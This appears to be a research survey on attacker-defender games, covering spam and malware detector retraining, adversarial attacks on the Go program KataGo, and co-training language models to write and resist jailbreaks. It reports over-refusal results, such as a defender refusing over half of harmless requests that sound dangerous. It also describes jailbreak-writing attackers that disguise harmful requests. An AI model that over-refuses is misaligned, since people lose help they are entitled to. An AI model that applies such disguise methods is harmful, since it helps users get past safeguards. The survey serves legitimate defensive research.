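In a simulation with six measured features per item, they varied *a* and the cost of blocking a good item. The figures are the attacker's average profit per bad item:

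| Cost of blocking a good item, relative to passing a bad one | No alteration | Free alteration (*a* = 0) | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Twice as high | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Ten times as high | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Even a modest penalty for altering items removes nearly all the benefit of doing so. Kantarcioglu and colleagues therefore advise choosing features that are hard to change, such as the internet address a message comes from, rather than features like its wording. The bottom row shows that a contest can also settle on terms that are bad for the defender. If the penalty for blocking good items is very high, the filter passes most bad items even when the attacker does nothing to disguise them.

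The stability depends on how quickly the defender reacts. The attacker holds back because it expects the defender to retrain the filter before the attacker benefits from a new disguise. If retraining takes months, a disguise that would fail against the next filter can still work well against the present one.

### Committing to a filter in advance

Leader-follower models, also called Stackelberg games, can reverse the order of moves. In a version published by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer in 2011 and summarised in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), the defender commits to a filter and the attacker responds with full knowledge of it. The defender therefore works out the attacker's best response to each candidate filter and picks the filter that performs best against the response it would provoke.

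In the earlier game, the developer drops the double guard whenever recent attacks have all used tactic B. Commitment would prevent this, because the developer would have to judge each option by the attack it would provoke. Guarding only against A would lead the attacker to use B, for a loss of 60 points, and guarding only against B would lead the attacker to use A, for a loss of 80. The double guard loses 25, so the developer would keep it. The best mixture of guards would lose 24.3, so committing to the double guard is less than a point worse.

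Holding to the commitment is the hard part, because recent attacks will again make the guard against A look unnecessary.

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider it usually too pessimistic to assume that the attacker has full knowledge, since email providers don't publish their filters. Lowd and Meek's results suggest that attackers can partly make up for not seeing the filter by testing it. *Strategic Classification* (2015) points out another limitation, that the 2011 model defines its equilibrium on the training sample rather than on the population the sample came from. The best filter to commit to for last year's messages may therefore not be the best for new ones.

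### Conditions for a single equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues studied games in which the defender and attacker move at the same time and their interests aren't exactly opposed. Such a game can have several equilibria. If the two sides play strategies from different equilibria, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both, so Brückner and colleagues looked for conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium.

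An equilibrium exists if each side's losses are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), each side chooses from a bounded range, and each pays a penalty that grows with the size of its move. The defender's penalty discourages large weights in the filter, and the attacker's discourages large changes to its messages. For the equilibrium to be unique, the two losses must also have the same curvature and the penalties must be strong enough:

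$$\rho_f\,\rho_a>\frac{\tau^2\,(c_f\cdot c_a)}{\lambda_f\,\lambda_a}$$

Here *ρ* is the weight each side gives its penalty, with *f* for the filter and *a* for the attacker, and *λ* is how sharply the penalty curves. The factor *τ* measures how far the slopes of the two losses are from cancelling, and the *c* terms are how much each message matters to each side. Another condition concerns how the costs of altering different messages interact. The more freely the attacker can change its messages, the more cautious the filter has to be. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) stated an earlier version of the theorem, but Christian Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 conditions replace that version.

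Retraining may not reach an equilibrium even when there is only one. Suppose a filter puts weight *w* on a feature that the attacker can shift by *x*. The filter minimises −*wx* + ½*ρ*<sub>f</sub>*w*² and the attacker minimises *wx* + ½*ρ*<sub>a</sub>*x*². Their best responses are *w* = *x*/*ρ*<sub>f</sub> and *x* = −*w*/*ρ*<sub>a</sub>, so the only equilibrium is *w* = *x* = 0. If the players take turns, each round multiplies *w* by −1/(*ρ*<sub>f</sub>*ρ*<sub>a</sub>). When both *ρ*<sub>f</sub> and *ρ*<sub>a</sub> are 2, *w* changes sign and shrinks to a quarter of its size each round, so play settles. When both are 0.5, *w* changes sign and grows fourfold each round until it reaches the limit of its range, then alternates between the two ends forever.

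### Why both sides randomise

When a filter's threshold is fixed, an attacker can know exactly how far it can go. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio give an example in which attackers and normal users access a target up to 100 times, with normal users averaging 20. An attacker gains 1 per access but loses 120 if the defender flags it. Attackers make up a fifth of users, and the defender gains 120 for catching one and loses 140 for each false alarm.

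If the defender flagged everyone with 30 accesses or more, attackers would stop at 29 and the threshold would catch only normal users. The defender would then want to move the threshold, and the attackers would adjust again. In most cases no pair of fixed choices is stable, so Dritsoula and colleagues derived the equilibrium in mixed strategies. Under their formulas, the defender in this example picks each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and otherwise flags nobody. Each access beyond 23 then earns the attacker 1 point but raises its chance of losing 120 points by 1/120, so the attacker gains nothing by making more or fewer.

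The attacker in turn has to leave the defender indifferent about where to put the threshold. For any number of accesses above 23, the gain from flagging attackers must equal the cost of flagging normal users:

$$0.2\times 120\times \alpha_i = 0.8\times 140\times P_i$$

Here *α*<sub>i</sub> is the share of attackers with *i* accesses and *P*<sub>i</sub> is the share of normal users with *i* accesses. The attacker therefore copies the upper part of the normal pattern, using each of these access counts about 4.7 times as often as normal users do. The defender flags only about 2% of attackers and 0.5% of normal users, but the defence still reduces each attacker's net gain to 23 points, from the 100 it could take if nobody were watching. A low detection rate can therefore mean that attackers have had to limit themselves.

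The penalty for false alarms, like the over-refusal penalty in the game with the double guard, doesn't depend on what the attacker does. Robinson's theorem therefore applies here too, so fictitious play would approach this equilibrium on average.

Dritsoula and colleagues assume that an attacker keeps its earnings even if the defender flags it. This fits a malicious app that makes money before the app store removes it. They acknowledge that it doesn't fit spam, since a blocked message earns nothing. For the same reason, it doesn't fit a jailbreak that the model refuses. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) also uses mixed strategies, but it gets them by letting both players randomise in a game like Brückner's. It proves that the equilibrium is unique under extra conditions.

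### Robust features and the sign flip

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) analysed adversarial training in which each side plays an exact best response to the other's last move. The linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and assigns the item to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total.

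The attacker can shift each feature of each item by at most *ε*. A feature has mean *μ* in class +1 and −*μ* in class −1. It is robust if |*μ*| is larger than *ε*, because the attacker then can't push its mean past zero. Otherwise it is non-robust.

Take a feature with *μ* = 0.2 and a limit of *ε* = 0.5. The classifier starts with a positive weight on it, since high values indicate class +1. The attacker does most damage by shifting the feature down by 0.5 in class +1 and up by 0.5 in class −1. In class +1, the rounds then go like this:

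| Round | Weight at the start | Attacker's shift | Mean after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | −0.5 | −0.3 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative | +0.5 | 0.7 | Positive |
| 3 | Positive | −0.5 | −0.3 | Negative |

After the first attack, low values indicate class +1, so retraining reverses the weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature the other way, and retraining reverses the weight again. A robust feature with a mean of 0.8 would still have a positive mean, 0.3, after the attack, so its weight would stay positive.

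Balcan and colleagues proved that a weight on a non-robust feature can never keep its sign from one round to the next, though it could drop to zero, which would end the flipping. They therefore considered data with one robust feature that is right only some of the time and many weak non-robust ones. If there are enough weak features, *ε* is more than twice their means and the penalty on large weights is strong enough, the classifier always puts substantial weight on them and never converges. The attack makes these features look more predictive than they are because it shifts every item in a class the same way. A feature with a mean of 0.2, for example, can look like one with a mean of 0.7.

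Yet the same game has an equilibrium, in which the classifier is unique and puts no weight on non-robust features. In equilibrium, the attacker shifts the example feature by only 0.2, which brings its mean to zero in both classes. The mean then no longer helps tell the classes apart, so the classifier ignores the feature, and the attacker loses nothing by shifting it less than the 0.5 allowed. An attacker that always shifts it by the full 0.5 never reaches this equilibrium.

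### Training against the attack that will follow

Balcan and colleagues also tested a method they call optimal adversarial training. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the strongest attack on any set of weights. They put this formula into the training objective, so that the attack changes along with the weights while the defender is choosing them:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i|\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

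Here *x* is an item, *y* its class and *w* the list of weights. The first part penalises items that are on the wrong side of the boundary, or too near it, after the attack, and the second part penalises large weights. In the example, a weight *w* on the feature changes the average margin by 0.2*w* − 0.5|*w*|, which is negative unless *w* is zero, so the defender chooses zero. The method is a form of commitment, because the defender judges each classifier by its performance against the attack that would follow.

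In an artificial dataset, one robust feature was right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust features together were far more accurate. Ordinary adversarial training produced a classifier that was right on 100% of unattacked items and 0% of attacked ones. Optimal adversarial training produced one that was right on 70% of both, so it was 30 points less accurate on unattacked items, but attacks couldn't affect it.

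The researchers then trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, allowing the attacker to change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. After ten rounds, the new method classified about 80% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 20% for ordinary adversarial training. The weights under ordinary training also kept changing by almost three times as much per round as those under the new method. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to half its range, the accuracy of both methods fell to 0%.

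Ordinary adversarial training did worse when the defender made more updates per attack. With one small update, the two methods did about equally well, because the attacker recomputes its attack before every change to the weights. With two updates, the accuracy of ordinary training on attacked images fell by 10 points, and with three by almost 20, because the defender fits an attack that is already out of date. Co-training that alternates after every step should therefore be less prone to this kind of flipping than full retraining on a fixed collection of attacks.

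The theorems and the new method both assume a linear classifier, and the theorems also assume that features are independent within each class. There is no comparable formula for the strongest attack on a neural network, so developers can only approximate the method by searching for new attacks during training.

### How a small cost removes the equilibrium

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker have no equilibrium. This looks like the opposite of Balcan and colleagues' conclusion, but the attacker in Pinot and colleagues' game incurs a small penalty for altering items, while the attacker in Balcan and colleagues' game incurs no penalty.

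When the attacker can shift features without penalty, in equilibrium it keeps shifting the feature with an unshifted mean of 0.2, even though the classifier ignores that feature. If there is any penalty for shifting, the attacker stops. The mean returns to 0.2 and the feature becomes informative again, so the defender will usually want to give it a positive weight. That makes the feature worth attacking, and the flipping resumes.

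The general proof follows the same logic. An attacker who is penalised for each alteration moves only the items close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. The strip just inside the boundary then loses the items that belonged there. Any items left come from the other class, so the defender does better to relabel the strip. This moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. Therefore no deterministic classifier is best against every attack, and a deterministic defender who moves first does strictly worse than one who can respond to the attack.

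Randomising helps here too. Pinot and colleagues proved that mixing any deterministic classifier, in suitable proportions, with a best response to its strongest attack lowers the worst-case error. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, using an adversarially trained classifier 80% of the time and a second one, trained on attacks against the first, the other 20%. Against an attacker who knew the proportions, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for the first classifier alone. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 83% to 80%.

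Earlier work left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a small example in which one exists. In that example, a deterministic classifier is wrong every time under attack, while a random mixture of two classifiers is wrong three quarters of the time. If the attacker always moves its items in the same direction, the defender can switch to a single classifier and cut the error to a half. But if the attacker also picks the direction at random, neither side can improve by changing strategy.

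### When these models settle

The cost of altering an item helps the contest settle in Kantarcioglu and colleagues' model but prevents it from settling in Pinot and colleagues'. The two results are compatible. In the simplest version of Pinot's game, the attacker gains 1 when an item is misclassified and altering the item costs between 0 and 1, so a successful attack always gains more than it costs. If altering an item cost more than 1, the attacker would alter nothing and the ordinary classifier would be stable. A fixed equilibrium can therefore exist when alterations are free or cost more than the attacker gains from them, and disappear when the cost is between those extremes.

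Most working attackers fall between these extremes, since evasion has drawbacks for them but is still worthwhile. In models of such attackers, the contest settles only if the defender does something other than retrain fully on the latest attack. The defender can commit to the filter that performs best against the attack it will provoke, provided it can predict that attack and keeps protections that look useless on current data. It can randomise, which stabilises the average result but not the outcome of any single attempt. Or it can update in steps small enough that the attack it trains on is never far out of date.

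## Laboratory rounds of attack and retraining in malware detection and Go

The mathematical models assume simple filters and attackers who always find the best move, so they don't show what happens when real systems are retrained. Researchers have tested this by retraining a malware detector or a game-playing program on attacks for several rounds, then optimising a new attack against the retrained system.

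### Retraining until no new attack appears

*A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) sets out the basic procedure. The developer trains a classifier, then runs an attack program on every malicious item in the training data. The program looks for changes that are acceptable to the attacker and would make the classifier label the item benign. The developer adds any altered version that isn't already in the data, labels it malicious and retrains. The procedure stops when a full run through the malicious items produces no new versions, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in tests on spam and handwritten digits.

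Old attacks stay in the data, so the classifier can't simply forget them the way Dalvi and colleagues' retrained spam filters did. If the number of possible items is finite, the procedure must eventually stop, but that limit is too large to matter in practice because 2,000 yes-or-no features allow 2²⁰⁰⁰ different items.

The procedure also comes with a guarantee. Let *β̂* be the final classifier, *T*(*β̂*) its loss on all the accumulated data, and *A*(*β̂*) its loss on the original data after the attack program has altered every malicious item. Then:

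$$\min_\beta A(\beta)\;\le\; A(\hat\beta)\;\le\; T(\hat\beta)$$

The second inequality holds because, when the procedure stops, every alteration the program would choose is already in the training data, so *T* counts it. A low training loss at the end therefore means that this attack mostly fails on these items. But the stopping rule only checks whether the attacks are already in the training data, so if the classifier can't fit all of that data, the procedure may stop while some attacks still work.

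The guarantee no longer holds if the developer removes old attacks or gives them less weight. It also covers only the attack program used in training. Finding the best alteration is often computationally infeasible, so Li and colleagues use a local search from several random starting points. A real attacker may find a better alteration. But people who tried to get spam past a filter by hand did much worse than the program. Retraining caused no significant loss of accuracy on unaltered items.

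An earlier method, from Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, accounted for attacks more directly when choosing a filter but could handle only about 30 features. They also found that filters relying on few features are easy to evade, because a spammer can replace a telltale word with a synonym or a misspelling. A defender would therefore prefer features that have no substitute.

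### Features that a malicious PDF has to keep

Malicious PDFs have some features of this kind. Many carry a script that attacks the reader's computer, and removing the script leaves a harmless file. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function.

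Tong and colleagues' main attacker could insert, delete and swap parts of a file, and received the detector's score after each attempt. It made new variants from the most promising earlier ones and ran them on an isolated computer to check that they were still malicious. Tong and colleagues retrained detectors on attacks built from 40 files, then ran the attacker again on 100 other files. For three of the detectors, the table gives the share of those 100 that got past.

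| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on real attacks | Retrained on simulated attacks | Simulated attacks, conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 84% | 4% | 38% | 13% |
| Hidost | 98% | 2% | 30% | 0% |
| PDFRate | 98% | 4% | 0% | Not applicable |

Retraining SL2013 on real attacks took ten rounds, and the attacker showed no clear sign of failing until after the sixth. By then the contest seemed to have settled, and the detector had lost almost no accuracy on ordinary files. But a different attack program, which only adds content, evaded most of the detectors retrained this way every time, because they had learned to resist only the methods of the attacker used in retraining.

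The simulated attacker changes the detector's list of features directly, without building a file. It is penalised for each change but can make changes that would stop any real malware from working, such as erasing the signs of its own script. Tong and colleagues therefore found the conserved features, 8 of the 6,087 that SL2013 uses and 7 of Hidost's 961, and prevented the simulated attacker from changing them. The resulting detectors did much better against the main attacker, as the last column shows, and blocked every attack by the program that only adds content. Hidost's accuracy on ordinary files fell slightly, mainly at settings that allow very few false positives.

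A detector can't rely on conserved features alone. One that used only SL2013's eight conserved features missed 11% of malicious files when set to block 4% of harmless ones. Another attack, which exploited a bug in how a version of PDFRate reads files, always evaded a detector based only on conserved features, but the version retrained with all its features caught 98% of those files. Tong and colleagues had less success against attacks that hide a malicious script inside a harmless document, because SL2013 and Hidost ignore some of the places where the script can go.

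### Training against every change of a given kind

A developer can train a classifier against a whole class of attacks without running rounds of attack to collect examples. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, treated a PDF as a tree with up to 42 main branches and defined sets of changes, such as inserting anything into one branch or deleting anything from one branch. A single branch can allow 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of features, far too many to try, so for each file the training program calculates an upper limit on the classifier's loss over the whole set of changes and adjusts the classifier to lower that limit.

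Chen and colleagues trained a detector on one-branch insertions and deletions. They could then prove that 99.7% of malicious test files would stay blocked whatever an attacker deleted from one branch, and 91.9% for insertions. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99.95% to 99.74% and raised the false positive rate from 0.07% to 0.56%.

They also tried ordinary adversarial training on the same kinds of change, which raised the false positive rate only to 0.15%. In a standard insertion attack, 84.6% of malicious files stayed blocked. But they couldn't prove that any of these files would stay blocked under every possible insertion, so a better search might have found many more successful attacks.

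The proofs don't cover larger changes. An attacker who could alter any part of a file and see the classifier's scores eventually got working versions of all 495 test files past the classifier with the one-branch guarantees. This took up to 475 feature changes per file, compared with 133 for the ordinary classifier. Chen and colleagues trained another classifier to resist insertions in all 42 branches as well, at a false positive rate of 1.89%. It still blocked 44% of the files after three weeks of an attack designed for it, but the attacker's search had stopped making progress, so a better attacker might have lowered that figure.

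### Windows and Android malware

*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared one round of retraining with repeated rounds for three families of Windows malware. The attacker could test files freely against the current detector and learned which changes, such as adding harmless content, helped most. The defender kept all earlier attacks in its training data.

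| Malware family | Success before retraining | After one round | After the last round | New evasive files found per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 96% | 6% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| DCRat | 96% | 90% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |
| Strab | 77% | 45% | 2% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |

Accuracy on ordinary files stayed the same or improved. Jurečková and colleagues conclude that the contest reached a practical equilibrium, but the evidence is thin. Judging from the percentages, each family had only about 50 malicious test files, so even a measured attack success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. The final attacker was also the tool that the defender had trained against.

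*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) was a larger Android study with a stronger test. It trained a neural network to choose which fragments of code from harmless apps to add to a malicious one. The additions leave the malware's own code working. In the defence experiments, the attacker received the detector's confidence after every change. McFadden and colleagues ran 15 rounds on each of seven detectors. In every round, they trained an attacker from scratch and added all its successful attacks to the detector's training data.

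Attackers of this kind succeeded almost every time against the original detectors. After 15 rounds, a new attacker succeeded 9.9% of the time on average. An older attack that the detectors hadn't trained on succeeded 16.3% of the time on average, but it still beat one detector 51% of the time. On ordinary apps, the detectors' F1 score for the first month fell from 80.4 to 74.8. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

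Training on the older attack instead gave much weaker protection. That same attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and the neural network succeeded 62.4% of the time. The older attack picks the fragment that looks best at each step, so it keeps returning to a small set of them. The neural network tries many combinations while it learns, and the detectors train on all those that work.

McFadden and colleagues then tested what happens when the attacker gains new options. They trained the detectors against attackers limited to half the code fragments. A new attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one with the full set succeeded 91.3%. The detectors' robustness was mostly limited to the changes they had been trained against.

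Resistance can also fade through routine updates. When McFadden and colleagues retrained the hardened detectors monthly using only ordinary new samples, the average success rate of saved attackers rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding one round of adversarial training to each update kept it at 0.6%.

### A superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these experiments began, plays far better than any human. But in 2023, researchers published an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games. Human amateurs could beat the attacker. The attacker led KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe until the attacker captured it.

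KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training games, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against these versions. The attackers could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. One beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games with a different ring attack, and another won 91% of games with an unrelated trick, though only when KataGo searched less. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Another ring attack then beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games.

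Tseng and colleagues also ran their own adversarial training for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 version. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender. In the table, search is the number of positions the defender examines before each move, and about 64 is enough for superhuman play. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation as a share of the defender's.

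| Defender | Attacker | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 version | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

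The fresh attacker started from an early version that hadn't yet learned the ring attack, and it never played against the defenders from the first eight rounds. It still found a new ring attack. The training had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, but also weakened its ordinary play. The 2022 version beat the final defender in 66% of normal games.

The cross-play matrix for the nine rounds shows escalation, with no sign of a cycle. Given enough search, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers beat earlier defenders. The defenders' training data included games from all previous rounds, which probably helped them keep beating earlier attackers.

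Changing the architecture didn't solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a later hybrid of a transformer and KataGo's type of network. According to Tseng and colleagues, the hybrid handled ring positions better but was still vulnerable.

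### Why the malware runs settled and Go didn't

In the malware experiments, success rates fell to low levels when the final attacker used the kinds of change that the defender had trained against. The rules of Go also limit the attacker to a fixed set of moves, but those moves can produce a vast number of games. Limiting the attacker's options helps only if training can cover them, either by calculation, as in Chen and colleagues' method, or because resistance to one attack carries over to similar ones. Resistance carried over poorly in Go, where the ring attacks differed mainly in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Those details made little difference to a human defender, but attacks that varied them repeatedly defeated KataGo.

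The ring resembles a conserved feature, since every attack in the nine rounds depended on a ring. Tong and colleagues gave their detectors the conserved features as inputs, but KataGo had to learn to recognise a dangerous ring from examples and never did so reliably. Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem. Finding attacks was the bottleneck in their nine rounds, taking 18 times as much computation as training the defender to stop them.

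A fixed number of rounds can give the wrong impression. The Strab contest seemed to be settling when the attacker found only 25 new evasive files in the third round, but it found 99 in the fourth. The DCRat attacker found 155 in each of three rounds, which looked like no progress, and then found none. In Go, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly because they had got stuck, and the ninth attacker beat the defenders from all those rounds.

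The amount of training the attacker receives can have the same effect. When McFadden and colleagues gave each new attacker the same amount, the number of new attacks fell sharply after five rounds. When they doubled the training every five rounds, new attacks kept appearing through all 15. A developer who kept the amount fixed could have stopped after five rounds and concluded that the detector was secure.

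These repeated-round experiments also reveal little about cycles, because the defenders kept training on old attacks.

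## Experiments that train small language models as attacker and defender

A jailbreak can be almost any text, whereas moves in Go must follow the game's rules and malware must fit the format of a program file. A developer therefore can't list every possible jailbreak and train against each one. Several research groups have instead trained one language model to write jailbreaks while training another, or the same one, to resist them. Most of these models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, small and cheap to train by current standards.

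### The co-training loop

Liu and colleagues' version, Self-RedTeam, starts from 26,000 short requests, half harmful and half harmless but similar in form. A harmful request might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one for a program that reads public government files. One model plays both roles. As attacker, it reasons in private and then rewrites the request. It should hide the aim of a harmful request without changing it, and make a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it harmless. As defender, it reasons in private, without access to the attacker's reasoning, and then replies to the rewritten request. A separate model, WildGuard, judges the rewritten request and the reply, and its verdicts determine the rewards for both roles.

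The defender gains a fixed amount for a safe reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains or loses a second amount depending on whether it was right to refuse. If both amounts are 1 point (an invented figure), the rewards are:

| Rewritten request | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | 0 | 0 |
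| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If half the requests are harmful, a defender averages 1 point by refusing everything, 0 by complying with everything, and 2 by refusing only the harmful requests. A safe partial answer to a harmful request scores less than a flat refusal, whereas OpenAI's newer reward usually favours the partial answer.

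With these rewards alone, the attacker would score highest by turning every harmless request into a harmful one, because only harmful requests can earn it points. The defender would then learn to refuse everything. Liu and colleagues therefore give the attacker an extra reward when the judge labels the rewritten request the same as the original, harmful or harmless. Both roles also earn a reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their output.

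One set of weights has to learn from opposite rewards, so the training program compares attacks only with other attacks and replies only with other replies before updating the model. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Even so, training made the model worse at ordinary conversation. In a standard comparison with another model's answers, the win rate of a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. The win rate was 38.1% when the researchers also trained the model to imitate its own earlier answers to ordinary requests.

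### A guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version of this game. The judge gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*) between −1 and 1, and a negative score means that the reply is unsafe. The attacker's strategy *π*<sub>A</sub> chooses prompts to lower the expected score, and the defender's strategy *π*<sub>D</sub> chooses replies to raise it:

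$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The theorem assumes that a plain refusal always scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. It states that in any equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt scores at least 0, so the judge counts it as safe.

The argument takes two steps. A defender could refuse everything and score 0, so the value of the game, *v*, can't be below 0. And if some prompt gave the defender an expected score below *v*, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the strategies wouldn't be in equilibrium. For every prompt *x*, therefore:

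$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,\pi_D(x))\big]\;\ge\; v\;\ge\; 0$$

A model that refuses everything also meets this standard without any training. The theorem doesn't address the difficult part, which is being safe while answering harmless requests.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the guarantee also covers only the average score. This matters for prompts that the attacker never uses in equilibrium. Suppose the defender gives a harmful answer (−1) to such a prompt a tenth of the time and an excellent one (+1) otherwise. The average is 0.8, which satisfies the theorem if the value of the game is 0.8 or less. But someone who sent the prompt 20 times would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one harmful answer.

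Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the defender to give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never uses. This rules out harmful replies, because a refusal would score better. But training uses only the prompts that the attacker writes, so it doesn't directly reward the defender for replying well to any others.

Both theorems also define "safe" as whatever the judge scores as safe, and both assume that training reaches an equilibrium, although learners that change gradually may cycle around it instead.

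Actual training also departs from the zero-sum game, because the rewards for format and for preserving the request's class have no matching loss on the other side. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvGame, which explicitly drops the zero-sum assumption and updates the attacker and defender simultaneously. Robinson's convergence theorem doesn't cover games that aren't zero-sum, and simultaneous steps spiralled outwards in the two-tactic example.

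### What each side learns alone

Liu and colleagues trained each role separately to find out whether both sides need to learn. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, according to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sorted them into 35 known tactics. In co-training, no tactic exceeded 30%. The attacker has no reason to abandon a tactic that works against a frozen defender, but a learning defender soon makes that tactic less effective. The attacker trained alone also kept the original request's class only about 60% of the time, so some of its apparent successes came from changing the request.

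The defender trained alone learned from a fixed set of attacks. It quickly became almost perfect on those, but did worse than the co-trained model on other attacks. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model, without the added imitation training:

| Model | Success of WildJailbreak attacks | Success of WildGuardTest attacks | Suspicious but harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
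| Before training | 74.2% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Defender trained alone | 51.4% | 9.4% | 98.3% |
| Co-trained | 27.2% | 5.4% | 95.5% |

The co-trained model refused slightly more harmless requests, but the increase was small compared with the drop in successful attacks. Imitation training narrowed the gap between the two models on WildJailbreak, with the defender trained alone at 50.5% and the co-trained model at 37.2%.

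Wen and colleagues made a similar comparison and got a different result. Their MAGIC system uses separate models for the two roles, because they expected opposite goals to interfere in a single set of weights. After full co-training, 19.8% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against their 7-billion-parameter defender, compared with 12.7% when the attacker stayed frozen. However, the co-trained defender answered 96.8% of harmless requests, compared with 91.6% for the one trained against a frozen attacker. In this experiment, the learning attacker seems to have reduced the defender's over-refusal without making it harder to jailbreak.

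In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the training attacks by training two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way but on different attacks. One copy learned from attacks by PAIR, a program that rewrites a prompt after each refusal. The other learned from an attacker that had found jailbreaks through reinforcement learning, without being given any examples. The researchers scored replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer.

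The defender trained on PAIR's attacks cut PAIR's average score by 87% on one set of requests and 72% on another. Against a different method, based on persuasion, it cut the score by 8% on one set and not at all on the other. Across five methods, it reduced scores by an average of 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the defender trained on the learned attacks. But the defender trained on the learned attacks answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, while Liu and colleagues measured 92.4% for the same Llama model before any such training. It answered 8% of the harmless requests set in games or fiction, so part of its improvement came from refusing a style that jailbreaks share with ordinary fiction.

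### A stalled attacker mistaken for an equilibrium

Wen and colleagues trained MAGIC's two models in turn, freezing one while updating the other. They then tested versions of the attacker and defender saved during training against each other, using 320 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection. The attacker improved at first, then the defender caught up, and after that the attacker made less and less progress. They concluded that the contest had gradually reached an equilibrium.

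Yu and colleagues later tested MAGIC's attacker against four models that had taken no part in its training. They compared it with the attacker from DACE, their own co-training system, and with a model that had no attack training at all. The table gives success rates on 600 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Attacker | Four outside models, average | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
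| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

Between steps 150 and 300, MAGIC's attacker became much worse at attacking every outside model and ended up weaker than a model with no training. Its low success rate against its own defender is therefore poor evidence that the defender had become strong.

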